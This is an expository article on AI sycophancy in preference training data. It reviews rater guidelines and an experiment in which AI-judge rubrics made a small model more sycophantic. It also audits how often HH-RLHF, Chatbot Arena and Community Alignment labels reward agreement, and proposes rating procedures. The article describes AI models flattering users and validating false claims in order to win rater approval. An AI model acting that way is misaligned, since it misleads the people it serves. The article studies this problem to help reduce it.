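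Many participants felt that advice to rest was no treatment at all, and one asked why he would take time off work to be told to go home. These reasons had little to do with flattery. They can help a developer understand how people will receive an answer, but they aren't evidence that antibiotics cure colds.

Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the same customary advice next to guideline advice with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time 85% of them mostly chose the guideline advice. So a developer can sometimes fix the answer instead of replacing the raters. But the study didn't test a similar explanation for the wrong treatment. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes chose well-argued falsehoods, so an explanation might also have led more people to choose antibiotics.

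### Where to spend expert time

A company with few expert hours should spend them where an expert's label is most likely to correct a lay one and where a mistake would matter most. Let $l$ be the share of lay majority labels that are right for some kind of request, $e$ the share of expert labels that are right, $w$ the harm done by a wrong label, and $t$ the minutes an expert needs for each pair. The benefit of each expert minute is then

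$$\frac{w\,(e-l)}{t}$$

The numbers in this table are invented, and the company has 1,000 pairs of each kind.

| Kind of request | Lay labels right ($l$) | Expert labels right ($e$) | Harm of a wrong label ($w$) | Minutes per pair ($t$) | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a medicine is suitable | 70% | 95% | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Whether a business plan adds up | 65% | 90% | 2 | 5 | 0.10 |
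| How to respond to a quarrel | 60% | 75% | 3 | 5 | 0.09 |
| The tone of an email | 85% | 80% | 1 | 3 | −0.02 |

With 100 expert hours, or 6,000 minutes, the company should have experts label all 1,000 medical pairs and use the remaining 1,000 minutes on 200 business plans. The total benefit is $1{,}000 \times 1.25 + 200 \times 0.5 = 1{,}350$. In the same time, experts could label about 333 of each of the four kinds, for a benefit of roughly 720. The figure for emails is negative because the expert knows less about what the writer wants than several ordinary readers do together.

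Clinicians disagree with each other, which is a reason to have two of them rate each medical pair. Even if the second rating didn't make the labels more accurate, the benefit per minute would halve to 0.125, which is still higher than for the business plans. The company could also use their disagreements to see where it has to decide on a policy.

To estimate $l$ and $e$, the company needs experts to label some pairs regardless of what the lay raters thought. It could set aside 600 of the 6,000 minutes for 120 randomly chosen pairs, which would leave time for 120 fewer business plans. This sample should include pairs on which all the lay raters agreed, since the raters may share a mistake.

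The formula only makes sense for questions that an expert can get right or wrong, such as the one about the café's missing rent, and not for the one about the café being closed on Sundays.

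## Writing rater guidelines that reward warranted disagreement

A company has to tell its raters what makes one answer better than another. If it asks only for the more helpful answer, a rater could reasonably pick the one that praises the café plan, because the café's owner was hoping for encouragement. But if it asks raters to reward disagreement, the same rater might mark down an answer for accepting that the café will close on Sundays.

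### What published guidelines ask for

The guidelines for InstructGPT, HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets ask raters to judge helpfulness from the asker's side, though not to agree with the asker. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in Nvidia's series, an answer got the lowest helpfulness score if it missed "the essence of what the user wanted". Correctness had a separate scale, so a flattering answer to the café plan could score well on helpfulness and badly on correctness.

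OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors that a helpful answer follows the user's intention. In the final evaluation, truthfulness usually came first, but contractors could still prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. OpenAI also told them that a good answer to a question with a false premise, such as why Hillary Clinton went to jail, has to reject the premise and not just call the reason unclear.

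The contractors also recorded whether each answer expressed a moral judgment, on a form that listed this alongside violent content and harmful advice. An answer telling the person in the park that they had littered would probably count as a moral judgment. The form didn't classify moral judgments as faults, but a contractor could easily have seen them that way.

Anthropic told the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. Otherwise it mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. It didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though clicking a link takes only a few seconds. Asking raters to value honesty therefore seems to achieve little unless they also have to check something.

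Nvidia's 2025 guidelines for HelpSteer3 contain the clearest instruction to favour answers that correct the user. Wang and colleagues told raters that when a question rests on a false premise, they should generally prefer the answer that addresses it. But this rule was part of the correctness criterion, which ranked second to overall helpfulness, and helpfulness depended partly on what the user was looking for.

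HelpSteer3 raters could tick the box for a missed false premise only if the omission made the answer confusing or misleading, and not if the answer followed a natural reading of the request. If the café owner asked for a slogan and mentioned her $800 a day in passing, an answer that just wrote the slogan would presumably pass. This restriction stops raters from rewarding pedantry, but a rater who hasn't noticed the missing rent won't find an answer that overlooks it misleading.

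### Would a warning be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has conjectured that fairly simple measures would remove most obvious sycophancy. Developers would tell raters not to reward it, show them a few good and bad examples, and train the model on requests where it is likely to occur. He argues that human feedback fails mainly when people can't recognise a bad answer, and that ordinary people can recognise the sycophancy in common tests. He doesn't claim that they would catch subtle cases.

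Greenblatt also suspects that preference training increases sycophancy as a side effect, not because raters directly reward it. If he is right, the labels have to correct sycophancy that came from somewhere else, which is why he wants training requests that elicit it. Yang and colleagues found that small models were already sycophantic before the preference stage, which fits this view.

The restriction to obvious cases leaves out many others. Even with a checklist, Chi and colleagues' lay raters missed many replies that endorsed the asker's interpretation. A warning also can't help a rater who sees that an answer agrees with the asker but doesn't know that the asker is wrong.

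A researcher could test the conjecture on people by giving two similar groups of raters the same pairs of answers and warning only one group about sycophancy. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only the instructions.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (2024) offers some indirect evidence on whether guidelines help. Nvidia told raters to focus on an answer's substance and had them write a short reason for each choice. A language model then sorted the reasons. Only 1.4% mentioned factors that the researchers class as sycophantic, such as an answer's similarity to the prompt, and 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers credit their guidance, but they had no comparison group without it. The written reasons may also miss some sycophancy, because raters may not know that they like agreement, or may describe the agreeable answer as "more helpful".

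*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement between raters on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 after Nvidia and its contractor clarified how to handle difficult cases, such as unclear requests. At least two people also reviewed every annotation during the project, so the clearer guidelines may account for only part of the increase. Raters who agree more may still share a preference for flattery.

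### An experiment with AI judges

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using AI judges instead of people. They asked whether instructions that emphasise an attractive quality, such as empathy, can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't.

The researchers began with 3,602 names of values and groups of values from an earlier study of real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each one was to make a judge favour sycophancy, and 2,072 passed this stage. The researchers shortlisted 200, favouring common ones. For each of these, the model looked at 20 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and predicted which a judge who strongly prioritised that value would choose. The researchers then picked a varied set of 20 from the values for which the model predicted the sycophantic answer at least 85% of the time. Because they selected values likely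 to favour sycophancy, the results don't show what an average set of guidelines would do.

Another model then wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy when asking for the rubrics, but several rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". If a company tells its raters to reward "supportive" answers without defining the word, some raters may interpret it the same way.

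The researchers trained a copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each of the 40 rubrics and one more with a neutral judge. For every request, the model wrote eight answers and the judge scored each from 1 to 5. Training then favoured answers that did better than the rest of their group. If $r_i$ is the reward for one answer, $\mu$ the average for the eight and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the strength of the push is

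$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ can give a slight preference a large effect. Suppose seven answers to the café owner score 4 and the most flattering one scores 5. That answer's $A_i$ is about 2.6, the same as if the other seven had scored 1. A rubric that consistently gives agreement one extra point can therefore reinforce it as strongly as one that gives it four, as long as the answers are otherwise equal.

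After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those whose judges suppressed them. This gap of 2.95 percentage points was small, but the emphasised version was more sycophantic for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, so it might have kept growing with more training.

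The neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, and suppressing them lowered it by only about 1. This matters for Greenblatt's conjecture because many of the suppressing rubrics told the judge to reward corrections and penalise false encouragement, and a one-point drop is far less than removing most of the problem. However, the rubrics contained no worked examples, the researchers hadn't chosen the training requests to bring out sycophancy, and a larger model might have learned more from the same scores.

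Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and this time the gaps went in both directions. For example, emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "realistic expectations" reduced it. So a company can keep asking for good qualities, but it should check whether its definition of each one rewards agreement.

### Judging the claim before the answers

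To reward only warranted disagreement, raters need a way to recognize it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed or implied a view, the answer moves toward that view, and the move makes the answer less sound. An answer can become less sound by, for example, accepting a bad premise or sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

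In one of their examples, a user complains that an adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other says that the adviser is probably too cautious and that there is little left to revise. Both replies are friendly, but only the second meets the third condition, because nothing in the user's message justifies the reply's certainty.

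This rule suits a rater who is judging a single answer. For preference pairs, it makes sense to separate the steps further and have the rater assess the asker's claim before she sees either answer. Cheng and colleagues found that validating replies changed people's view of who was in the right, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes fell for well-argued falsehoods. A rater who has already committed to a view of the claim should be harder to sway. The procedure would go like this:

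1. **The claim.** The rater reads only the request and writes down what the asker is claiming or assuming. She looks up what she can and marks each claim as sound, wrong, uncertain, or the asker's own to decide. If she doesn't know, she passes the pair to someone who might.
2. **The answers.** She notes how each answer treats each claim, then uses the table below to pick the better answer on substance.
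3. **The tone.** She compares warmth and politeness only if the two answers are about equally good on substance. HelpSteer3's raters treated length in a similar way, as a tie-breaker.

| The asker's claim | Answer agrees | Answer disagrees | Answer doesn't address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | Fault | Acceptable |
| Wrong | Fault | Good, if its reasons are correct | Fault, if the asker may act on the mistake |
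| Uncertain or disputed | Fault, if it treats the claim as settled | Fault, if it treats the opposite as settled | Acceptable, if little depends on the claim |
| The asker's own choice or feeling | Good | Fault, unless the choice rests on a mistake or harms someone | Acceptable |

The four rows simplify Bhattacharjee and colleagues' seven categories of claims, which separate, for example, religious beliefs from experiences that nobody else can verify.

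The café owner's plan includes 200 coffees, an $800 profit and closing on Sundays. Answer A calls this a great plan, accepts the $800 profit figure and draws up a six-day schedule. Answer B points out that she hasn't subtracted her costs, then tells her to open on Sundays because weekends are busy.

Before seeing either answer, the rater works out that $800 is the café's sales, not its profit. If ingredients cost $1.20 a cup and rent is $250 a day, the owner would keep $310 before paying wages. The rater marks the profit claim as wrong and what to do about Sundays as the owner's choice. Answer A is then faulty on profit and good on Sundays, while B is the reverse.

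Each answer has one fault, so the rater has to compare the harm each fault could do. The owner might sign a lease because of A, but she can easily ignore B's advice about Sundays, so B is the better answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader similarly labels mixed answers by their most serious failure. Answer A is warmer, but the difference in substance is too large for tone to matter.

"B is better" is still a risky label for training, because a reward model could learn from it to favor answers that overrule people's family arrangements. To avoid this, the company can use the rater's notes and ask her to edit B so that it accepts the Sundays, as Llama 3's annotators could edit the answers they chose. It can then train on the edited answer as preferred to A.

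A company could also add a simple rule, such as marking down answers that open by praising the asker, which raters could apply quickly and would rarely disagree about. But raters may mostly do this already. In two studies reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), a total of 586 people each read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot. The more a reader thought the chatbot was fawning, the less they trusted it and the lower they rated its information. Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with either rating, and readers who noticed more of it also tended to find the chatbot more empathetic.

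These are correlations, and the readers weren't choosing between answers. Still, they suggest that outsiders need less help spotting obvious flattery than spotting quiet agreement, such as an answer that doesn't praise the plan but bases a whole budget on the $800.

### How consistently people apply such rules

Li and colleagues tested their three-condition rule on 48 invented exchanges, covering factual questions, feedback on work, career and personal advice, emotional support and higher-stakes situations. Three people labelled them independently, using written guidelines. The table gives their agreement as a percentage and as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

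| Judgement | Same label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user expressed a view? | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Does the answer move toward it? | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Does this make the answer less sound? | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Agreement was highest on whether the answer had become less sound, which is encouraging because that looks like the hardest of the three questions. But two of the three raters had co-written the paper and presumably understood the rule better than a new contractor would. The researchers had also written many of the exchanges to be clear examples of one category or another. Chi and colleagues' trained raters agreed much less about endorsement in AI replies to real posts, and results in ordinary use would probably be closer to theirs.

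Raters seem to find it easier to identify the position an answer takes than to judge whether the answer should have taken it. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), human annotators labelled a model's stance toward people's actions or opinions with a kappa above 0.70, using instructions the team had refined over several rounds. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three annotators judged whether each of 300 answers suggested that the asker had done something wrong. They gave the same label 75.2% of the time on average, even though all three were co-authors.

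Some of this disagreement comes from careless reading. Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants mark which considerations a chatbot had raised, and pairs of assistants agreed 72.9% of the time. The researchers calculate that this would happen if each assistant were right about 84% of the time and made mistakes independently. On the same assumptions, a majority of three assistants would be right about 93% of the time. It is therefore well worth paying three raters to record what each answer did, but having three helps less when they judge the claim, since people often share mistaken beliefs.

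Raters can also use the Social Sycophancy Scale, which has them score eight statements, such as "Appeared eager to please A", from 1 to 5. Rehani and colleagues tested it on chatbots told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in one study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in another. Ordinary readers can therefore tell the two apart when the difference is large.

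The scale's reliability figures of 0.86 and 0.83 measure how consistent the answers to its eight statements are with one another, not how far two raters agree about the same conversation. The scale also doesn't account for whether the user was right, so a chatbot that supports a sound view gets a higher sycophancy score than one that disputes it. For preference labels, the scale could help with the tone step, but a company that used it to choose the better answer would reward disagreement whether or not it was warranted.

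### Changing what raters see

Guidelines ask raters to ignore the asker's opinion, but a company can also hide that opinion from them at first. At the claim step, for example, the rater could see "A café sells 200 coffees a day at $4 each. What is its profit?" without the owner's figure or her excitement. The full message would appear later, because the rater needs it to judge whether an answer agrees with the owner and whether it takes her Sundays into account.

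Hiding the asker's opinion is harder when it runs through the whole story. Someone who writes that a friend "obviously" ignored her at a party has mixed an event with an interpretation. A rewriter who tries to separate them might remove something important, such as the fact that the friend had done the same thing twice before. A smaller change is to present the message as somebody else's, so that the rater assesses a stranger's conduct before judging what an assistant should tell that stranger.

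*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* applies this change of framing to AI models. A model first evaluates a post as an unspecified person's, then evaluates the same text as a message from its user, and the researchers check whether its stance shifts. A company that uses AI judges might benefit from having them evaluate a claim as an unspecified person's first. The experiment doesn't show whether human raters would judge differently under the two framings, and a rater who didn't write the post already knows that it isn't hers.

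Cheng and colleagues tested one change to what people see, though their participants played the asker rather than the rater. Validating replies made participants feel more in the right even when the replies were labelled as coming from an AI.

For quarrels, a company might want to show raters both sides, but it usually has only the asker's. It could have a model write the other person's version, but raters might treat the invention as evidence. If the man skipping his sister's wedding hasn't said why they fell out, a made-up account from the sister could make him look cruel or entirely reasonable. Asking the rater to write down one fact that could change her mind about the dispute would be safer. If the answer depends on such a fact, she can mark the claim as uncertain and prefer an answer that asks about it.

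### When raters reward disagreement too much

A rater who has just read a page of warnings about flattery may start to prefer answers that contradict people who are right. Her $b$ in the earlier formula would then be negative. The table shows how often three imaginary raters would choose the better answer, assuming as before that it is always one point better on the merits.

| Rater | Asker is right | Asker is wrong | 70% of askers right | Half of askers right |
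|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours agreement ($b=1.5$) | 92% | 38% | 76% | 65% |
| No bias ($b=0$) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Favours disagreement ($b=-1.5$) | 38% | 92% | 54% | 65% |

If a company tests its raters only on common misconceptions, the rater who favours disagreement will score highest, at 92%. The rater who favours agreement will score highest on ordinary requests, where most askers are right. The unbiased rater will come first only when the test has a reasonable balance of both. Companies should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of case.

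The test set in the experiment with AI judges contained claims that were invalid, contested or impossible to verify, but none that the researchers had marked as simply valid, so a model that contradicted everyone would have scored perfectly on avoiding inappropriate agreement. Some of the suppressing rubrics could well encourage that. One included an instruction to favour answers that "question the user's account", which is poor advice when a user has accurately described what happened.

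Current raters don't appear to favor answers that challenge valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted strong challenges to valid claims in three preference datasets. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected answer contained such a challenge, while in 2.2% only the preferred answer did. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. A company could calculate the same figures before and after it changes its guidelines. If answers that challenge valid claims start to win more often, the new wording encourages too much disagreement.

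It could also slip matched pairs of requests into the raters' normal work. In one version the café owner says she will have $800 a day in sales, and in the other she says $800 a day in profit. Both versions come with the same two answers, one accepting her figure and the other objecting that she has left out her costs. A careful rater should choose the objection only when the figure is sales, while one who has learned to like objections will choose it both times.

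Written reasons provide a further check. Li and colleagues asked annotators to name what had become less sound in an answer and explain it in a sentence or two. Guidelines could require the same of a contractor who marks down an answer for agreeing. She might write "accepts $800 as profit without subtracting rent". If all she can write is "too positive", a reviewer should look at the pair again.

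Sixteen of the pilot's 48 exchanges would also make useful training material for raters. In ten, the answer moves toward the user's view without becoming less sound, and in the other six, it changes position because the user supplies new evidence. In one of the ten, a user feels embarrassed after a presentation and asks for reassurance and honesty. The reply says that the embarrassment makes sense, that one awkward presentation doesn't define anyone's ability, and that the useful next step is to pick one or two moments to improve.

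## Measuring how far a set of labels rewards agreement

A company that has rewritten its guidelines still has to find out whether its raters favour agreement, and so does an outside auditor who has only a published dataset. The labels don't record why the rater preferred an answer, so the auditor has to work out what the asker claimed, whether the claim was sound, and which answer agreed with it.

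### The audit step by step

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited three public datasets this way, using an LLM judge (the grader) to read the requests and answers. Repeating their audit would take five steps.

1. Keep only the requests that contain a claim. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe hasn't said anything that an answer could agree or disagree with.
2. Label the soundness and topic of each claim. The requests in these datasets contained between 2.1 and 2.5 claims on average, and the researchers classified each request by its least sound one. The café plan would therefore count as invalid because of the $800, even though nothing is wrong with closing on Sundays.
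3. Score how agreeable each answer is, on the scale from 0 to 6 below.
4. Compute the agreeability margin, which is how often the preferred answer has the higher score minus how often it has the lower one.
5. Compute the margin again for each combination of soundness and topic.

| Score | Type of answer | How it might treat the café's "$800 a day in profit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | Points out that $800 is sales, not profit |
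| 1 | Soft challenge | Suggests checking whether the figure allows for costs |
| 2 | Clarifying question | Asks what she pays in rent |
| 3 | Neutral | Describes how cafés usually track their profits |
| 4 | Omission | Helps with the rest of the message and ignores the figure |
| 5 | Implicit validation | Builds a budget on the $800 |
| 6 | Explicit validation | Congratulates her on the $800 |

Suppose the preferred answer is the more agreeable one in 40 of 100 pairs, the less agreeable one in 25, and level with its rival in 35. The margin is then +15 percentage points. If $m$ and $l$ are the shares of pairs in which the preferred answer is more and less agreeable, and $N$ is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

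$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m+l-(m-l)^2}{N}}$$

When half the pairs are tied and the margin is small, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes roughly 2,100 pairs, and an auditor needs that many for each combination of soundness and topic she wants to report.

### Three datasets compared

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those with a claim. For Community Alignment, they paired the chosen answer with each of the three rejected answers.

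| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers playing the asker | Visitors who had asked | Annotators in five countries |
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
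| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margin depends both on how much raters favour agreement and on how often the two answers differ in agreeableness. Among pairs that weren't level, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena ($35.5/60.4$ and $28.4/48.2$), so HH-RLHF has the larger margin (+10.6 against +8.6) only because fewer of its pairs were level. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer won 52% of the time, so the small margin reflects a weaker preference as well as more level pairs.

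The researchers also report that in Community Alignment the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. It is hard to tell whether this low figure is reassuring without knowing how often one answer was more agreeable than the other three. If that happened in 21% of cases, annotators choosing at random would have picked the most agreeable answer in about 5.3% of all cases.

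Chatbot Arena's +23.4 on invalid moral and interpersonal claims is the most worrying figure in the table. The researchers published margins for selected groups of more than 100 pairs but did not give their sizes, so the estimate could be imprecise. Even if this group had just over 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which would leave the estimate well above zero. If the other two datasets' groups were that small, the true margins behind their +3.4 and −2.3 could easily be zero.

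The margin also depended on whether the asker seemed open to correction, which the grader judged from signs such as defensiveness or an invitation to criticise. Among Chatbot Arena visitors who made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Among those who made a valid claim and seemed closed to correction, it was +21.8.

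Between requests where a mistake could do little harm and those where it could do a lot, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps real askers want reassurance most when they have most to lose, while paid workers become more careful when a topic is serious. The audit can't test this, because the two groups rated different answers to different questions.

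### How far to trust the grader

All of these figures depend on an AI model's grading of tens of thousands of conversations. To check the model, three of the researchers independently judged whether each of 299 answers agreed inappropriately with the asker, then discussed their disagreements and settled their labels. The model matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92%. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority had marked as inappropriate agreement, along with 24 that the majority considered acceptable. In a separate test on 99 examples, it matched 93% of the labels that five experienced annotators and the researchers had agreed on.

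The grader is therefore good at finding inappropriate agreement but reports it somewhat too often. Neither test checked whether the grader can tell which of two answers is more agreeable, which the margin depends on. To check this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared it with two other AI models on pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict (A, B or level) on only 54 to 61% of pairs, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41.

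Despite this, the overall margins were similar whichever model did the grading. They ranged from +7.1 to +10.6 for HH-RLHF, from +8.6 to +10.2 for Chatbot Arena, and from +1.5 to +3.4 for Community Alignment. Search researchers similarly found that judges who disagreed about individual documents still produced similar rankings of search engines. An auditor can use such a grader to estimate an average, but a company that used it to decide which labels to delete would delete many of the wrong ones. The researchers repeated only the overall margins with the other models, so the +23.4 still depends on a single grader.

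### Why the gaps can't be credited to who rated

The datasets differ in almost everything besides who rated the responses, so the bottom row of the table is not strong support for separating the asker from the rater. In that row, real askers seem to reward agreement with their bad moral claims, people playing the asker seem to do so a little, and Community Alignment's annotators seem not to do so at all.

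The datasets differed in their requests, answers and rating instructions. Factual claims appeared in 92% of HH-RLHF requests and 59% of Community Alignment requests. In Community Alignment, 37% of requests contained a claim about the asker's own character or abilities. Chatbot Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and many more askers who seemed closed to correction. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, so one may be better for reasons unrelated to agreement. Chatbot Arena's visitors voted for the answer they liked, while Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to look for helpful, honest answers.

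Two datasets can have different margins even when the same people rated both, because the mix of requests differs. Suppose the raters' margin is +15 on valid claims and +5 on invalid ones. The overall margin would be +13 in a dataset with 80% valid claims and +9 in one with 40%. An auditor can correct for this by giving each kind of claim the same weight in every dataset, but reweighting won't correct for differences in the answers or instructions.

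Results within Community Alignment suggest how large such effects can be. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims that askers made about themselves. This 24-point difference between two kinds of request in one country's labels is almost as large as the 26-point difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims.

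### A stronger and a weaker reading

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from the same labels. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF in 2023 and concluded that the data does reward sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the asker's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

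$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\alpha_2\phi_2+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each $\phi$ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are tied. Each $\alpha$ is the weight that raters appear to give that feature. The weight on matching the asker's beliefs has much the same role as $b$ in the earlier formula, and truthfulness and most of the other features serve as proxies for the merits, $q$.

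With these weights, the formula predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Matching the asker's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though sounding authoritative mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the asker's beliefs but was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56% of the time. This corresponds to a $b$ of at most about $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24.

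This comparison is more careful than a raw margin, because it doesn't credit agreement with wins that came from being more truthful or better written. But it relies on GPT-4 to identify the more truthful answer, and any error GPT-4 missed could make agreement look more attractive than it was. The feature also covers preferences, not just beliefs. If someone says she is vegetarian and a rater prefers the recipe without bacon, the formula counts that toward matching the asker.

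In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) also concluded that preference data rewards sycophancy. They used GPT-4o to mark three behaviours in preferred and rejected answers. *Validation* meant emotional reassurance such as "your feelings are valid", *indirectness* meant offering suggestions instead of telling the asker what to do, and *framing* meant accepting the assumptions behind a question. They made one comparison on 1,445 requests for personal advice from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and another on 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

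| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but those in framing were not. Three expert annotators had checked the marking on 450 examples, and GPT-4o's marks matched their majority 83 to 88% of the time, depending on the behaviour. The marking seems reliable enough, but it doesn't show whether the asker was right. A reply that tells a grieving man his feelings are valid counts as validation, and few people would want a rater to mark it down. Framing is closest to the fault that matters most in the café plan, where an answer accepts the $800 and builds on it, but the preferred answers were not significantly worse than the rejected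 ones on framing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues favour the weaker reading. They argue that the preference for agreement is small and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter. They also report more direct evidence, which is how often only one answer in a pair agreed inappropriately. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. The gaps look tiny, at about 2 points or less.

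They look small partly because both answers had the same mark in at least 80% of pairs. In pairs where only one answer had the fault, the faulty answer won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF ($8.8/15.2$), 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A rater who cared about inappropriate agreement would usually choose the other answer, unless the faulty one was much better in some other way. Raters did not do this in any of the three datasets. Some of the "faulty" answers were probably acceptable, since the grader reports too many faults, and raters would have had good reason to choose those answers. But such mistakes would have to be very common to hide a strong dislike of inappropriate agreement.

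So the weaker reading seems right about flattery in general, and the stronger one seems partly right about the cases that need correction. Most labels in these datasets don't reward flattery, but they don't penalise it much either. A model may already be sycophantic before the preference stage, as Yang and colleagues found in small models, and labels that favour the faulty answer half the time would do little to remove that sycophancy.

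Rewarding warranted agreement could also cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreeing earns a reward, without learning that the reward depends on the claim being valid. They did not test this by training a model on these labels. In their separate experiment with AI judges, rubrics chosen because they strongly favored agreement made a model slightly more sycophantic.

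### Raters who agree can share a bias

Companies usually check their labels by measuring how often raters agree with each other, which can't reveal a bias that the raters share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how such a bias could survive in a large dataset. They are concerned with the conditions in which people rate, and suggest that workers under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material all day, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Their paper is a proposal and has no data from raters, so nobody knows whether this happens. The arithmetic applies to any shared bias, though. If a share $f$ of labels comes from people whose preference has shifted by $\delta$, the overall preference becomes

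$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is what it would have been without the shift. Suppose two answers are equally good, so $p_0$ is 50%, and a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has moved 15 points toward the comforting one. The comforting answer then wins 53% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of 53%, and brings it no closer to 50%. Testing the reward model on labels held back from training won't expose the problem either, if the same kind of people wrote them.

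Working conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. When raters share an employer, a schedule and a set of instructions, their choices tend to be alike, and each extra rater adds less new information. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of labels by the *design effect*,

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike their choices are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is 20.9, so their labels are worth about as much as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for this kind of work.

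A company might instead check whether each rater rates consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that many don't. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

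When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. Few verdicts would have flipped if those raters had only been adding random noise. The more consistent half of the raters had scored requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. A company that filters its raters for consistency may therefore adopt a stricter standard without meaning to.

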